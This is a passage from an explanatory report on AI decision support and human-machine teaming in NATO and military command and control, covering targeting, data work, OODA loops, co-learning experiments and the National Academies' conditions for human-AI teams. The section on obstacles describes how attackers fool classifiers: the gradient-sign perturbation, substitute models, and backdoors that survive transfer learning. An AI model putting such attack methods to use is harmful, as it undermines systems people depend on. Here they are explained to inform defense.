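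To do this well, the software would need a model of the oil network and of the analyst, including the mistakes she tends to make. It would also have to explain its objections in terms she can assess. A language model can now hold the conversation, which was the hard part in 2018. Choosing when to interrupt is still difficult, because an analyst who gets an objection to every sentence will stop reading them. The virtual analyst may also share her errors. If both work from the same false report, it can find a gap in her reasoning but has no basis for questioning the report.

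### Five ideas for joint targeting

To find out what AI might do in practice, Kerbusch and colleagues examined NATO's joint targeting cycle, the procedure a joint headquarters uses to select targets and decide how to affect them, with or without lethal force. They considered deliberate targeting, which staffs plan in advance, and came up with five ideas for using AI.

| Task | Who gets help | What the software would do | Expected gain |
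|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target system | Intelligence analysts | Combine images, intercepted signals and reports into one model | More targets, found sooner, including types the analysts don't know well |
| Setting priorities | Staff who draw up the target list | Calculate the effect of attacking each part and how long it lasts | Faster priorities that others can trace and question |
| Choosing the means | Staff who match capabilities to targets | Generate combinations of lethal and non-lethal actions and play them out | A better view of each plan's strengths and weaknesses |
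| Assigning forces | Planners and the joint force commander | Distribute scarce forces and prepare alternatives ahead of time | Quicker reassignment when the situation changes |
| Assessing results | Analysts who judge whether the operation worked | Select useful indicators and generate competing explanations | Better-directed damage assessment |

In the proposal for setting priorities, the result of the calculation depends heavily on human choices, such as the time period the commander considers. Suppose one refinery produces 60 percent of the opponent's oil income and would take ten weeks to repair. All the oil passes through a pipeline junction that would take two weeks to repair. Over ten weeks, destroying the refinery costs the opponent six weeks' income, and destroying the junction costs it two. If the commander cares only about the next two weeks, the junction is the better target,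 because destroying it still costs the opponent two weeks' income, while destroying the refinery costs it only 1.2 weeks' income.

The ranking therefore depends on a time limit that someone has to choose. If the refinery also supplies heating fuel to a city, decision-makers must choose how much weight to give that. Kerbusch and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it forces decision-makers to state their preferences. Stating them makes the reasoning easier to trace, but a numerical score can also make a rough guess about harm to civilians look like a measurement.

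They also hoped that software would find effective targets that people find counterintuitive. These recommendations are the hardest for an officer to check, because a surprising target may reflect a real weakness in the oil network or a mistake in the model, and both look the same on the screen.

Several phases of targeting would use the same world model, and Kerbusch and colleagues thought AI might lead staffs to merge some of those phases. Sharing a model saves work, but any error in it affects every phase that uses it. If the model overstates the refinery's importance, the staff will put the refinery high on the target list, assign aircraft to it and measure success by the damage to it, while the opponent's income hardly changes. The staff could guard against this by checking the opponent's income with a source that was not used to build the model.

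### What NATO had done with its own data

At the same meeting, *Lessons Learned from Initial Exploitation of Big Data and AI*, by Street, Lenk and colleagues, described what NATO's Communications and Information Agency had tried. Most of it was work needed before anyone can build a world model, such as finding, cleaning and labeling data. The agency had met all the difficulties that engineers often call the four Vs of big data: volume, velocity, variety and veracity.

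The problem with the archives of the International Security Assistance Force, the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan, was their volume. The mission had produced several hundred terabytes of data in 13 years, and users and backup systems had copied many of the files to several places. Using part of the archive, the agency showed that software could find duplicates from their contents and from metadata such as author and date. Finding duplicates saves storage and labor. It also helps intelligence analysts, who may otherwise mistake four copies of a report under different names for four separate reports.

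Comparing every file with every other takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n files, or about 500,000 for 1,000 files and 50 million for 10,000. This growth is quadratic, although Street and colleagues describe the growth in processing as exponential when software compares new records with all earlier ones. Software can save time by computing a short code, called a hash, for each file and comparing the codes. Different files occasionally produce the same hash, so the software must check the full contents before declaring a match.

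Velocity is the speed at which new data arrive. For its management dashboards, the agency copied data from nightly backups of its finance, personnel and project systems, so that the analysis couldn't damage the live systems. Day-old data are good enough for managing a budget but would be useless for tracking a rocket truck. The agency automated most of the daily loading and experimented with live data streams. It still relied on people elsewhere to report changes to the source systems, because a new file format in one of them could put wrong figures on the dashboards.

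Variety means that data come in different forms from different places. Data scientists can answer more questions by combining them, but two systems may use the same name for different things. A field called "range" might hold the distance to a target in one database and the name of a practice area in another, so data scientists need help from people who know each system. Secrecy adds a difficulty that businesses rarely face, because NATO allows large data sets to move only to a network with a higher classification. The most complete data therefore end up on networks that few people can access.

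Veracity is the accuracy of the data. The agency wanted software to extract "battlespace objects", the things of military interest named in a mission's reports. It trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on reports from which analysts had already picked out the objects, and then applied it to other reports. In some NATO systems, however, analysts describe the same object in different ways, which makes the training examples inconsistent. Street and colleagues noted that software can also show where people's labels differ and who might need more training.

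The agency also tried to predict the security classification of documents that had never received one. A random forest from an open-source toolkit performed about as well as a patented algorithm on the same documents. Both this project and the extraction of objects ran short of computing power, and the team often had to train on only part of its data, which made the results worse.

### What 70 percent agreement means

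Street and colleagues wrote that machine learning rarely agrees completely with human assessment, and that in many uses people consider agreement above 70 percent very good. They concluded that machine learning was unlikely to fully replace human decision-makers. They said it should instead give decision-makers an overview and indicate where to look, which they called decision support, not decision-making.

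Suppose software and an analyst each classify 1,000 documents and agree on 700. This doesn't show which was right about the other 300. The result is also hard to judge without knowing how often two analysts would agree. Researchers rarely measure this, as Street and colleagues point out. If two analysts would agree on 750 documents, the software agrees with the analyst almost as often as a second analyst would, but if they would agree on 980, it agrees much less often.

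Accuracy also depends on the mix of documents. If 700 of the 1,000 belong in the "restricted" category, a program that labels everything "restricted" will get 70 percent right without analyzing any text. The errors also differ in severity, since labeling a secret document as public could expose a source, while labeling a public document as secret only restricts access to it unnecessarily.

The conclusion was reasonable in 2018, but it depends on the software of the time being inaccurate. More accurate software weakens it, particularly for sorting documents. Still, even a program whose results matched analysts' judgments 99 percent of the time couldn't be held responsible for the consequences of a decision.

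### Opaque models, false inputs and scarce data

In *Possibilities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Military Applications*, Svenmarck, Luotsinen and colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency set out three obstacles to using machine learning in the armed forces. They focused mainly on deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple calculations.

The first obstacle is a lack of transparency. A neural network that steers a car can have several hundred thousand parameters, and nobody can tell from them why it turned left. A developer can choose a simpler model, such as a list of if-then rules. Svenmarck and colleagues cite a medical example in which such a list predicted the risk of stroke about as well as other methods. For tasks that need a neural network, the developer can add explanations, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced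 the result. Some highlighting methods are misleading and may mark a part of a vehicle that is hidden behind a wall.

Research on how people explain things to each other suggests that they usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and that they expect one or two causes rather than a complete list. An officer whose software recommends the northern route will probably ask why it didn't recommend the southern one. A useful explanation would give her the main reason or two, which she would otherwise have to find for herself in a table of 40 weighted factors.

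Opponents can also deceive these models. Svenmarck and colleagues show a photograph of a minivan that a classifier identifies as a Siberian husky after changes that a person can hardly see. An attacker who has the model can calculate in which direction to change each pixel:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and its gradient ∇L shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the error. Every pixel then changes by the same small amount, ε. An image has so many pixels that these changes can together alter the result. For the minivan, the researchers used a method that repeats small steps of this kind.

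An attacker who doesn't have the model can send it inputs, record the outputs, train a substitute on them and use the substitute to work out how to alter inputs to fool the original. In the field, this might mean a camouflage pattern on the ground that misleads a drone. Developers can make models more resistant by also training them on altered images, but Svenmarck and colleagues found no complete defense. They advised armed forces to limit outside access to their models and defenses, which is difficult in an alliance whose members want to share them.

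The last obstacle they name is scarce training data. Armed forces collect plenty of data for debriefings, but often not in a form that software can learn from. One remedy is transfer learning, in which a developer takes a model already trained on a large data set and adapts it with a small amount of military data. Another is to generate artificial examples. A flight simulator can produce images of aircraft in any weather and label each one correctly, because the aircraft type is set before the image is drawn. But a model trained on these images may perform poorly on real photographs.

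Transfer learning can make a model easier to attack. Svenmarck and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model for US traffic signs to misread a stop sign with a particular sticker. When they adapted the model to Swedish signs, stickers still made it much less accurate. An armed force that downloads a model because it lacks data may also get a weakness that somebody planted in the model.

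### What NATO has done since

An STO team called IST-173 followed up on the Bordeaux meeting. The gaps it identified led to a new activity in modeling and simulation. In its 2021 highlights, NATO STO listed a project that fits this description, on using AI-augmented simulation in training and in comparing courses of action.

Many of the problems with data remained. Granak, Reding and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Review*, surveyed the organization's AI research from 2010 to 2021 and found that command and control still lacked automatic ways to clean data, judge sources' credibility, adjust for cognitive biases and detect circular reporting, in which several sources repeat one report and so seem to confirm it. They recommended explainable AI and noted a shortage of labeled military data, as Svenmarck and colleagues had four years earlier.

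By 2024, the organization had a prototype called ANTICIPE for exploring how AI could improve command and control decisions, according to NATO STO's *STO Highlights*. NATO has made more concrete progress with documents. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that develops future capabilities, describes several tools, some of which continue the work that Street and colleagues began.

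One of them, AI FELIX, reads the formal correspondence a headquarters receives, labels each document with details such as its subject and classification, and sends it to the right team. The command trained it on tens of thousands of documents and reports that it cut processing time by 80 percent. It also reports that the software labels documents better than people do, which suggests that the 2018 remark about 70 percent agreement is out of date for this kind of work. The command gives no error rate, though, and a warning sent to the wrong office may wait there unread.

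Another tool, AIDA, answers questions from staff on NATO's classified network. It retrieves relevant documents and uses them to write an answer with citations, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This eases the shortage of training data, because a general language model can use NATO's files without being trained on them. Officers can use the citations to check where a statement came from, but not whether the document is still correct. If the archive contains several copies of the same mistake, the answer may cite it several times.

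The Political-Military Assisted Decision Making project comes closest to Kerbusch and colleagues' world model. Its designers intend it to read reports and public sources around the clock and compare them with a structured description of what matters to NATO. It would add important new information, draw inferences and propose ways to fill gaps in the staff's understanding. The designers want it to notice minor signs that together point to a threat. In separate experiments, the command has used language models in wargames to simulate both sides' strategies, similar to the 2018 proposal to play out options.

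In April 2026, NATO's defense innovation accelerator invited companies to submit software for planning, simulation, targeting support and wargaming (NATO DIANA, 2026). It offered up to ten of them €100,000 each to demonstrate their products in a simulated setting. The software should be able to work with NATO's Maven Smart System, a digital platform for running operations, which became fully operational in August according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). In its challenge statement, NATO DIANA hopes for models that help commanders anticipate outcomes and alternatives, and for ways to question the models in ordinary language. Kerbusch and colleagues had wanted the same use of simulation eight years earlier, and NATO was still paying for demonstrations of it.

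*Coalition Operations*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that the main barriers to AI decision support in coalitions are political or bureaucratic. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian research institute ICDS, describes uneven AI adoption among European members and warns that they need to be able to use advanced models without the United States. Replacing a frontier language model is much harder than what NATO's agency could do in 2018, when it could match a patented algorithm with free software.

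NATO members also differ on how much they let software do. In January 2026, the STO released a study of meaningful human control, which, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, examines how to balance human decisions with increasingly autonomous systems. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, argues that NATO has largely succeeded in making its members' machines work together but hasn't settled whose authority governs them. Suppose two allies share a system that proposes strikes faster than anyone can properly review them. One ally requires an officer to approve each strike, and the other lets the system fire under supervision. Oktenli wants each country to declare its rule in a form the software can read before the system enters service, so that the allies discover the disagreement while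 they still have time to negotiate.

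## Joint human-machine intelligence: linking a human and a machine decision cycle

At the Bordeaux meeting, Blaha, then at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (a US government research center), proposed a machine OODA loop to run alongside Boyd's human one. Blaha wanted the two loops to produce joint human-machine intelligence, in which decisions come from the interaction between them.

Officers usually think about someone else's OODA loop in order to disrupt it. Blaha pointed out that people can get only so much faster, so they gain more by predicting what an opponent will decide. Prediction also helps within a team, because an officer who can tell that a colleague is about to make a mistake can step in early. Blaha suggested that this may sometimes be more useful than predicting the opponent. When the team includes software, the officer and the software each need some way to anticipate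 what the other will do.

### The machine's loop

The machine OODA loop is as general as Boyd's. It describes how a machine gets from data to action, not how to program a machine to imitate human thought. It can apply to a single drone or a network of computers running several kinds of algorithms.

Suppose the frigate watching the unidentified aircraft has tracking software. At the observe stage, the software takes in radar returns, images and network messages as fast as its connections and sensors allow. It also monitors its own activity while it is switched on. At the orient stage, it interprets all this information. Blaha identified a machine counterpart for each of the five elements in Boyd's orientation box.

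| Human orientation | Machine orientation | What it contributes to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic heritage | Chip architecture | The physical layout of the hardware, which affects its speed and the decisions it can handle |
| Cultural traditions | Operating system | The formats and programming languages that everything else has to use |
| Previous experience | Machine intelligence | Stored knowledge, such as trained models, databases and settings |
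| New information | New information | Sensor data and changes in the state of the algorithms |
| Analysis and synthesis | Analysis and synthesis | Ways of combining results from different programs |

Some of these parallels are loose. A crew's traditions affect whether anyone dares to say that the aircraft might be an airliner, but the choice between Windows and Linux has no comparable effect on how software classifies the aircraft. In a machine-learning system, most of what corresponds to belief or habit comes from training. Blaha puts training under machine intelligence, so that one element includes much of what Boyd divided among three.

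The comparison still helps in finding out why the partners disagree. Like two officers looking at the same screen, the officer and the software may interpret a radar contact differently because they have learned different things. For instance, the software's training data may have contained few off-course airliners.

At the decide stage, the machine selects a response and may make several decisions in one pass. For example, the tracking software could raise the aircraft's priority and point a camera at it simultaneously. Most of the machine's actions change only its own processing or what appears on the officer's screen. Blaha expected that people would rarely let machines take actions known to harm someone, particularly in war, but the loop does not rule this out, since its diagram would be the same if a navy connected the act stage to a missile launcher.

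### Adding a model of the operator

Blaha then added a sixth element, "human models", to the machine's orientation and connected it to the other five. It contains mathematical or computer models of the machine's user. Some come from psychology, such as the cognitive architecture ACT-R, a program that carries out tasks the way people do and so predicts what a person will notice and how they will respond. Others describe the body, such as how it reacts to altitude. With these models, the software can make predictions about its user as well as itself and the outside world.

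Her example is a future fighter jet, taken from a 2012 article called *The Quantified Warrior*. The jet's computers monitor more than 1,000 streams of data about the condition of the aircraft. Engineers know how to do that part, because they have good models of aircraft and flight. Monitoring the pilot takes several different models:

- A model of how pilots use the controls would recognize which maneuver the pilot is attempting.
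- A physiological model would estimate whether the pilot is about to lose consciousness from lack of oxygen.
- A model of stress in speech would judge whether the pilot sounds calm.
- A social model would estimate whether the pilot trusts a drone enough to accept it as a wingman.

In 2018, Blaha thought that onboard computers could already run such models. The unsolved problems, in her view, were how to combine predictions about the pilot with predictions about the aircraft, and how to communicate the result to the pilot and to commanders on the ground. If the oxygen model predicts that the pilot will faint in 20 seconds and the maneuver model indicates that he is dodging a missile, the computer needs a rule for deciding whether to take the controls.

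The danger is that software can draw what Blaha calls "perfectly logical inferences" from a wrong model of the operator. Imagine that the frigate's air-defense officer stops talking and using her console because she is on the phone to civil air traffic control. Her software's model treats silence and inactivity as signs of overload, so the software clears her screen of everything except the closest threats. This removes the airline schedule just when she needs it.

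Software that simplifies an officer's screen when it detects overload can often do so when she doesn't need it, even if its model is fairly accurate, because serious overload is rare. Suppose she is overloaded for 50 minutes in every 1,000, and the software classifies her state correctly 90 percent of the time whether she is overloaded or not. It will detect 45 of the 50 overloaded minutes, but it will also report overload in 95 of the other 950. It will therefore simplify her screen for 140 minutes, and she will have needed the help in about a third of them. Designers could reduce the harm by having the software offer to simplify the screen instead of doing it unasked, though the offer also interrupts her.

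A good model of the operator is also a security risk. Blaha wanted to use the same kind of model to help disrupt an opponent's decisions, and an opponent who stole the frigate's model could learn from it what the ship's officer tends to miss.

### Loops that exchange messages

Blaha proposed two ways to link the human and machine loops. In concurrent loops, the person and the machine work independently and send each other messages. Each treats a message as outside information and takes it in the next time it observes. Blaha and two colleagues had argued in 2017 that human-machine teams generally work like this. The partners have a common goal and divide the tasks, but they have no shared memory, handle information in different "languages" and communicate over noisy channels. Computer scientists describe programs of this kind with process algebras, formal notations for processes that run at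 the same time.

This arrangement suits partners who can't stay in contact. Blaha's example is an uncrewed vehicle in contested airspace, where radio transmissions may not be safe. The vehicle and its operator work separately until they can exchange information again. If one drops out, the other continues with the last information it had, which may be wrong by then. For example, an operator who learns that a target building is a clinic can't relay this to the vehicle while it is out of radio contact.

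Messages also wait at the receiving end. Suppose the frigate's software sends a message at a random moment to an officer who returns to observing every 60 seconds. The message is equally likely to wait any time from zero to 60 seconds, so the average wait is 30 seconds, and one message in four waits more than 45 seconds. An aircraft flying at 250 meters per second covers 7.5 kilometers in 30 seconds.

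Real officers don't look at regular intervals, which makes the average longer. If T is the time between one look and the next, and E stands for an average, the average wait is

E[T²] / (2 · E[T])

If the intervals alternate between 30 and 90 seconds, the officer still looks once a minute on average. But E[T²] is (900 + 8,100)/2 = 4,500, so the average wait rises to 4,500/120 = 37.5 seconds. The wait rises because a message arriving at a random time is more likely to fall in a long interval. Her longest intervals probably come when she is busiest, which may also be when the message matters most.

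After the wait, she still has to interpret the message and fit it into her picture of the situation. An alarm would get her attention at once but would interrupt her thinking. A modest and plausible use for human models is to predict when she is about to finish a step. The software might then hold a routine message for ten seconds and sound the alarm only for an urgent one.

The independence that causes these delays also means that neither partner has to wait for the other, so the software can update its tracks hundreds of times while the officer thinks. Blaha notes that this benefit disappears if one partner needs a reply before continuing.

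### Loops that feed each other

In integrated loops, each partner's actions provide the other's observations. Blaha considers this important where people experience the world only through a machine. For example, someone who controls a satellite or defends a computer network can't check the screen against what they see directly.

The operator and the software still interpret and decide separately, but they take turns passing new input to each other. Suppose the software takes one second per turn and the operator takes 60, and each needs the other's output to complete a turn. A full round then takes 61 seconds, and making the software ten times faster saves only 0.9 seconds. Messages no longer wait for the operator to check for them, because she is already looking at the software's output, but her speed still largely determines how long each round takes.

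Blaha wanted the software to show the operator its decision as well as its action. If the software turns a satellite's camera to a new area and displays only the new picture, the operator may not realize that the camera has stopped watching the old area. How much the software should explain depends on what the operator needs to observe and how she interprets it. Blaha expected models of humans to help determine how much explanation to give.

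The software also needs a way to interpret the operator's actions. When she closes an alert, she may be agreeing with it, rejecting it or clearing space on her screen. Software that treats all three as rejection will learn to stop sending alerts she valued. A model of the operator could estimate which she meant by comparing the click with what she was doing just before it.

If either partner becomes unavailable, the integrated activity stops. Designers can avoid this by letting the partners switch to concurrent operation until both are back. Blaha gives the example of a shift change, when the machine runs by itself between operators. During that time, it can't account for changes that a person would have had to enter. If the outgoing operator heard by phone that a friendly unit would be testing the network at midnight but didn't enter it, the software may report the test as an attack to the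 incoming operator, who has no reason to doubt the report.

### When a partner is out of the loop

Blaha argues that the out-of-the-loop problem, which researchers usually look for in the person, can also affect the machine. She uses her two loops to show where this can happen.

The officer may reason wrongly about the machine. She might believe that her tracking software checks airline schedules when it doesn't, and so take its "hostile" label as ruling out an airliner. In concurrent loops, she may also act too early, before a message from the software reaches her. Her own messages may never reach the software. If she has established by radio that the aircraft is civilian but the software doesn't receive this, it will go on calculating when to fire. The software may also receive everything she sends but misinterpret it because its model of her is poor.

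Blaha remarks that people do not yet hold machines equally responsible for such failures, and thinks they should if machines are to be equal teammates. This is good advice for an accident investigator, who would then check what the software communicated before blaming an inattentive officer. But it doesn't work as a statement about accountability, because responsibility still has to fall on the people who built the software, bought it or chose to rely on it.

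Blaha's proposal is a conceptual model, and her paper reports no experiment. She didn't claim to have the only solution or to know how engineers should build one. A test would have to compare the decisions of the same team with and without a human model, or linked in each of the two ways, probably task by task. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey whose contributors include the US Army's research laboratory, still lists explanations, the division of roles and benchmarks that work at scale among the field's main challenges.

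### Whether language models supply the missing human models

Blaha expected designers to build the human models from psychology and physiology. Language models may offer a shortcut, because they are trained on an enormous amount of human writing and can already infer a good deal about a person from what she types. A current model could plausibly use an officer's questions from the past hour to infer that she suspects an attack, detect that she hasn't mentioned civil traffic, and word its explanation for someone who knows radar well.

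That covers only part of what Blaha had in mind. A language model can't detect that a pilot is short of oxygen without a sensor and some knowledge of how that pilot's body responds. It also starts with a model of people in general, whereas the frigate's software has to predict one particular officer at the end of a night watch. ACT-R produces a specific forecast of behavior that researchers can compare with what people do. A language model's account of the officer's state of mind may be fluent, but it isn't a tested prediction. To show that a language model can do the same job as ACT-R, researchers would have to record its forecasts of what officers will notice or do next and check them against what happens, including when the officers are tired and under pressure.

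The closest recent counterpart to Blaha's fighter jet is a pilot's assistant called VIPR. According to RealClearWire's *The Machines Are Here* (2025), a commentary enthusiastic about the technology, VIPR tracks the pilot's intentions, predicts the opponent's maneuvers and gives tactical advice. Pilots in early simulations survived longer and performed better with it. The commentary attributes the predictions to graph neural networks, which represent objects and the relations between them, and the advice to reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. VIPR therefore offers some support for giving software a model of the pilot's intentions, but none for using a language model to do it. Since VIPR also predicts the enemy's maneuvers, the pilots' better survival may have had little to do with its model of the pilot.

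Software with an explicit model of its human partner may have an advantage over software that only observes the partner's behavior. In psychology, a theory of mind is the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and intentions to others. Van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, report the argument that software with a formal theory of mind can more easily infer a person's plans. They add that such software probably understands a situation differently from a person, and that its model of the person needs constant adjustment as events change.

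### People and machines that learn about each other

Blaha also suggested building a common orientation through shared experience, as Boyd recommended for human teams. She claimed that machines have a one-sided advantage here, because engineers can give software a model of people but can't program a person to reason like a machine. She is right about programming, but people can still learn to predict a machine, and Dutch researchers have tested what happens when they do.

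Karel van den Bosch of TNO and Adelbert Bronkhorst had written about human-AI cooperation for the Bordeaux meeting. A year later, *Six Challenges for Human-AI Co-learning* (van den Bosch, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, 2019) set out what such cooperation would require of the machine. Like a person, it should have a mental model of the task, its own role and the roles of others. It should also be able to express its beliefs and intentions and clarify them when asked. Blaha's human models would meet only the requirement to represent others. The rest concerns the person's understanding of the machine, which her diagram leaves largely to transparency and explanation.

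In co-learning, people and AI adapt to each other and learn together over time. It can happen by itself, as when one partner notices the other struggling and helps. Designers can also prompt it with what TNO calls learning design patterns, which are planned exchanges meant to teach the partners something about each other.

TNO's *Human-AI Co-Learning* (2021) describes a first experiment, done for the Dutch defense ministry, in which 35 participants each worked with a robot in a simulated search for disaster victims. Only the person could treat victims, and only the robot could clear rubble from the entrance of a building, so neither could succeed alone. Unknown to the participants, a TNO employee was controlling the robot. Researchers often use this method, called "Wizard of Oz", to study how people respond to a machine that nobody has built yet.

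All participants did the task twice. In the first run, the robot's behavior was deliberately suboptimal, and participants who understood why could correct it. The control group then went straight to the second run, while the other group first had two learning sessions. In one, the robot explained its earlier behavior by showing what it had known and intended at the time. In the other, the participant gave the robot a new rule, and the robot explained how the rule would change its behavior.

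The sessions taught participants what the robot didn't know and how to correct it. In the second run, these participants paid more attention to the robot's behavior and described it more accurately, but their teams performed no better at the task than the control group's.

Van den Bosch and his colleagues suspected that the participants had treated the robot as a tool and hadn't realized that learning about it would help the team. For the 2025 study, they designed another simulated rescue task, set in an area hit by an earthquake, in which the partners had more to gain from working together. Some of the work required both partners, and the rest could be done alone but went faster with help. Compared with the earlier study, participants liked the robot more, interacted with it more and showed more commitment. Those who had the learning sessions again understood their partner better than those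 who didn't, but the researchers again found no improvement in the team's performance.

These two results matter for Blaha's proposal, which rests on the assumption that partners who understand each other will decide better together. One possible reason they didn't is that people need effort and practice to use what they know about a partner, and rarely adapt at the first opportunity, according to research cited by Van den Bosch and his colleagues. A participant who has just learned why the robot chooses the wrong building may need several more rescues before she starts sending it elsewhere. The task may also have left little room to improve, and TNO limited its conclusion to that task.

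The experiments also measured how well people understood a machine, whereas Blaha's human models are meant to help a machine predict people. The 2025 study deliberately left the AI's own learning for later. Hamouche et al., who apply co-learning to the control of electricity, rail and air traffic networks, also concentrate on the human side. Co-learning might still work in a headquarters despite the lack of improvement, because planning an operation with a staff of hundreds is very different from searching for victims with one robot. But the results show that a developer can't use officers' understanding of a system as proof that they will decide better with it.

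### Human-machine teaming in an operational headquarters

Military organizations have adopted the idea with more confidence than the experiments justify. A British government paper, *Concept information note 4* (2024), calls the growing use of human-machine teams in decision-making "inevitable, necessary, and desirable".

The most direct attempt to apply joint human-machine intelligence at the level of a joint force commander is *Finding Pathways for Human-Machine Teaming in Command and Control at operational level* (Saylam, Bakx et al., 2025), a paper presented in Stockholm in November 2025. Saylam, Bakx and colleagues wrote it for two NATO-accredited centers and the Swedish Defence Research Agency. They reviewed research and doctrine, interviewed experts and examined two systems in use, the US military's Project Maven and Ukraine's Delta. The experts came from NATO's Command and Control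 Centre of Excellence (C2COE), where three of the five authors also worked, so the interviews aren't an independent check on the paper's ideas.

Blaha drew two loops, whereas Saylam and colleagues treat a headquarters as a socio-technical system, in which people, machines, procedures and training all affect one another. They warn against adding AI to separate parts of an old structure. Faster planning software, for example, would save little time if approval took as long as before.

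They call their goal "true teaming". NATO C2COE's *Workshop*, which reports a discussion of the paper, describes this as people interpreting, adapting and staying in control while machines learn and adapt alongside them. Machines should learn from people's preferences and from how the team works. Exercises should be realistic and include situations that make both partners learn about each other. This approach is close to van den Bosch's co-learning and uses his term "learning design patterns".

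They also want officers to have system literacy, an understanding of the whole arrangement that lets them supervise and challenge its output. *System Literacy*, from JAPCC, the air power center that co-produced the paper, describes how an operator's job changes from finding things in the data to validating what the machine has found. She also helps set the conditions that determine what the machine can detect, such as data quality and sensor configuration. For the frigate's officer, this would mean knowing that the tracking software has no airline schedules and getting them added before the ship sails.

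One of the paper's seven recommendations corrects a weakness in Blaha's account, which calls for people and machines to develop a common orientation. Saylam and colleagues warn of "over-alignment", in which the partners come to think too much alike, and recommend regular checks from outside the team and exercises with diverging scenarios. If software learns an intelligence officer's preferences for a year, it may begin to rank reports as she would, and she will then learn nothing new from its agreement. A team needs enough common understanding to communicate quickly but enough difference for one partner to catch the other's mistakes. Neither paper specifies how much is enough. Software should probably learn how an officer likes to receive information but keep her opinions about the enemy out of its assessments.

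The paper also recommends rethinking command hierarchies so that roles, authority and the machine's autonomy can shift with the situation. Aircrews already hand over control to each other, and a headquarters under missile attack may have good reason to give its software more freedom than in a quiet week. But every shift has to be clear to everyone involved. If the software is set to reassign drones without approval but the officer expects to be asked first, the drones can go to the wrong place even though both have followed their instructions.

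Workshop participants said that trust takes time to build and that officers must keep practicing skills that machines take over. They proposed wargames to test the new arrangements, which would start to supply the missing evidence. NATO C2COE's *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026), which followed from the workshop, emphasizes culture, system literacy, trust and training. One participant asked what exactly humans can do better than machines. That question is harder to answer now than it was in 2018, when Blaha could assume that engineers would have to add human-like reasoning to the machine.

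## What the National Academies say a human-AI team needs

Blaha described how a person and a machine might exchange information and decisions, but not what the pair needs in order to perform better than either would alone. In 2021, the US Air Force Research Laboratory asked the National Academies, private institutions that advise the US government on science, to study that problem. The request came from the laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies how people perform in military systems. The laboratory worried that existing research was too weak to guide the design of systems that contain AI.

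### An expert review

Mica Endsley, the engineer known for the three levels of situation awareness, chaired a committee of 11 specialists in fields such as psychology, AI and military operations. Their task was to identify what designers of command and control systems should consider, what researchers didn't yet know and which studies would help most. The task excluded robots and the pairing of crewed with uncrewed aircraft.

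Over nine months, the committee reviewed published research, held a two-day online workshop in July 2021 and met online to agree on its findings. It ran no experiments, so many of the findings are judgments, which the committee usually labels as such. Outside experts commented on a draft, but the National Academies did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Several committee members had done some of the research under review, which qualified them to assess it but may also have inclined them to recommend more of it.

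### What makes a group a team

The committee took its idea of a team from research on human teams, much of it military. A team's members have different roles and depend on each other to reach a shared goal. A human-AI team has at least one person and at least one AI system, normally under human authority.

By this definition, a soldier and her map aren't a team, however much she relies on it. Five people who each report to the same officer and wait for separate orders aren't a team either. An AI system qualifies as a team member only if its work and other members' work depend on each other and it can do some of its work without instructions. The National Academies committee treats this autonomy as a matter of degree. A spacecraft that puts itself into a safe mode when it detects a fault has a lot of autonomy to protect itself, but may have none to change its destination.

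Team members don't have to be alike. People, dogs and drones took part in the response to the 2021 apartment building collapse in Surfside, Florida, and nobody expected the dogs to search the way a firefighter would. The committee thinks teams of people and animals may be a better comparison for human-AI teams than all-human teams are, because AI, like animals, has very different abilities from people.

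The people and the AI do not have to be equal members of the team. The committee gives people authority over the AI because people are legally and morally responsible for what the team does, and because they work better when they are actively engaged. The second reason supports giving people real work as well as a veto.

### Four conditions in an air operations center

The National Academies committee judged that a human-AI team will outperform both the people and the AI working alone only if the people can do four things. Suppose a planner at an air operations center manages the next day's schedule for 40 aircraft. At 2 a.m., a tanker due to refuel 12 of them breaks down. Her software proposes a new schedule, and crews start their briefings at 4 a.m.

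- She must understand the software and predict what it will do. If she knows that it assigns every tanker's full load and keeps nothing in reserve, she will expect a schedule with no room for delays.
- She must trust it appropriately. Its fuel calculations are reliable, so checking them all would waste time. Its map of enemy air defenses is a week old, so she should check the routes.
- She must make accurate decisions with its input. She sees that one flight now passes a missile battery that moved yesterday. Canceling the flight would be safe for the crew, but troops on the ground may be counting on it, and a delay of an hour might be better.
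- She must be able to control it in time. She needs to delay that one flight without the software rearranging the other 39, and before it sends the schedule to the squadrons.

Failing to meet any one of these four conditions can undo the others. If the software sends out the schedule at 3:30 and she finishes her correction at 3:40, the correction is too late even if her judgment is good. If each condition held 90 percent of the time, independently of the rest, all four would hold only about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). In practice they affect each other, since a planner who can't predict the software will probably also misjudge when to trust it.

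The committee also cites a 2019 NATO list of what people need for meaningful human control. The list overlaps with the committee's four conditions but leaves out trust and adds freedom of choice. This addition is useful because a planner could meet all four conditions and still have little control if her commander expects her to accept every proposed schedule.

### Goals, communication and coordination

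Team members can have different goals as long as these don't conflict with each other or with the team's overall purpose. The National Academies committee admits that the exact meaning of "goal alignment" is unclear. At the air operations center, one officer may want to keep fuel in reserve while another wants to launch as many flights as possible. Software that maximizes the number of flights in effect favors the second officer's goal, and the team should know this.

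Members also need to get information to the right person at the right time. In one experiment the committee describes, two people and a software "synthetic teammate" controlled a remotely piloted aircraft. The software could communicate in a restricted form of English but didn't anticipate what the others needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed their work on targets. They also began to adopt the software's habits, and coordination broke down across the whole team. A software teammate that coordinated well subtly coached the people to do the same.

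This experiment is a good reason to test the team as well as the software. Testers who checked only the software's messages could have found every one correct and missed the damage to how people worked together.

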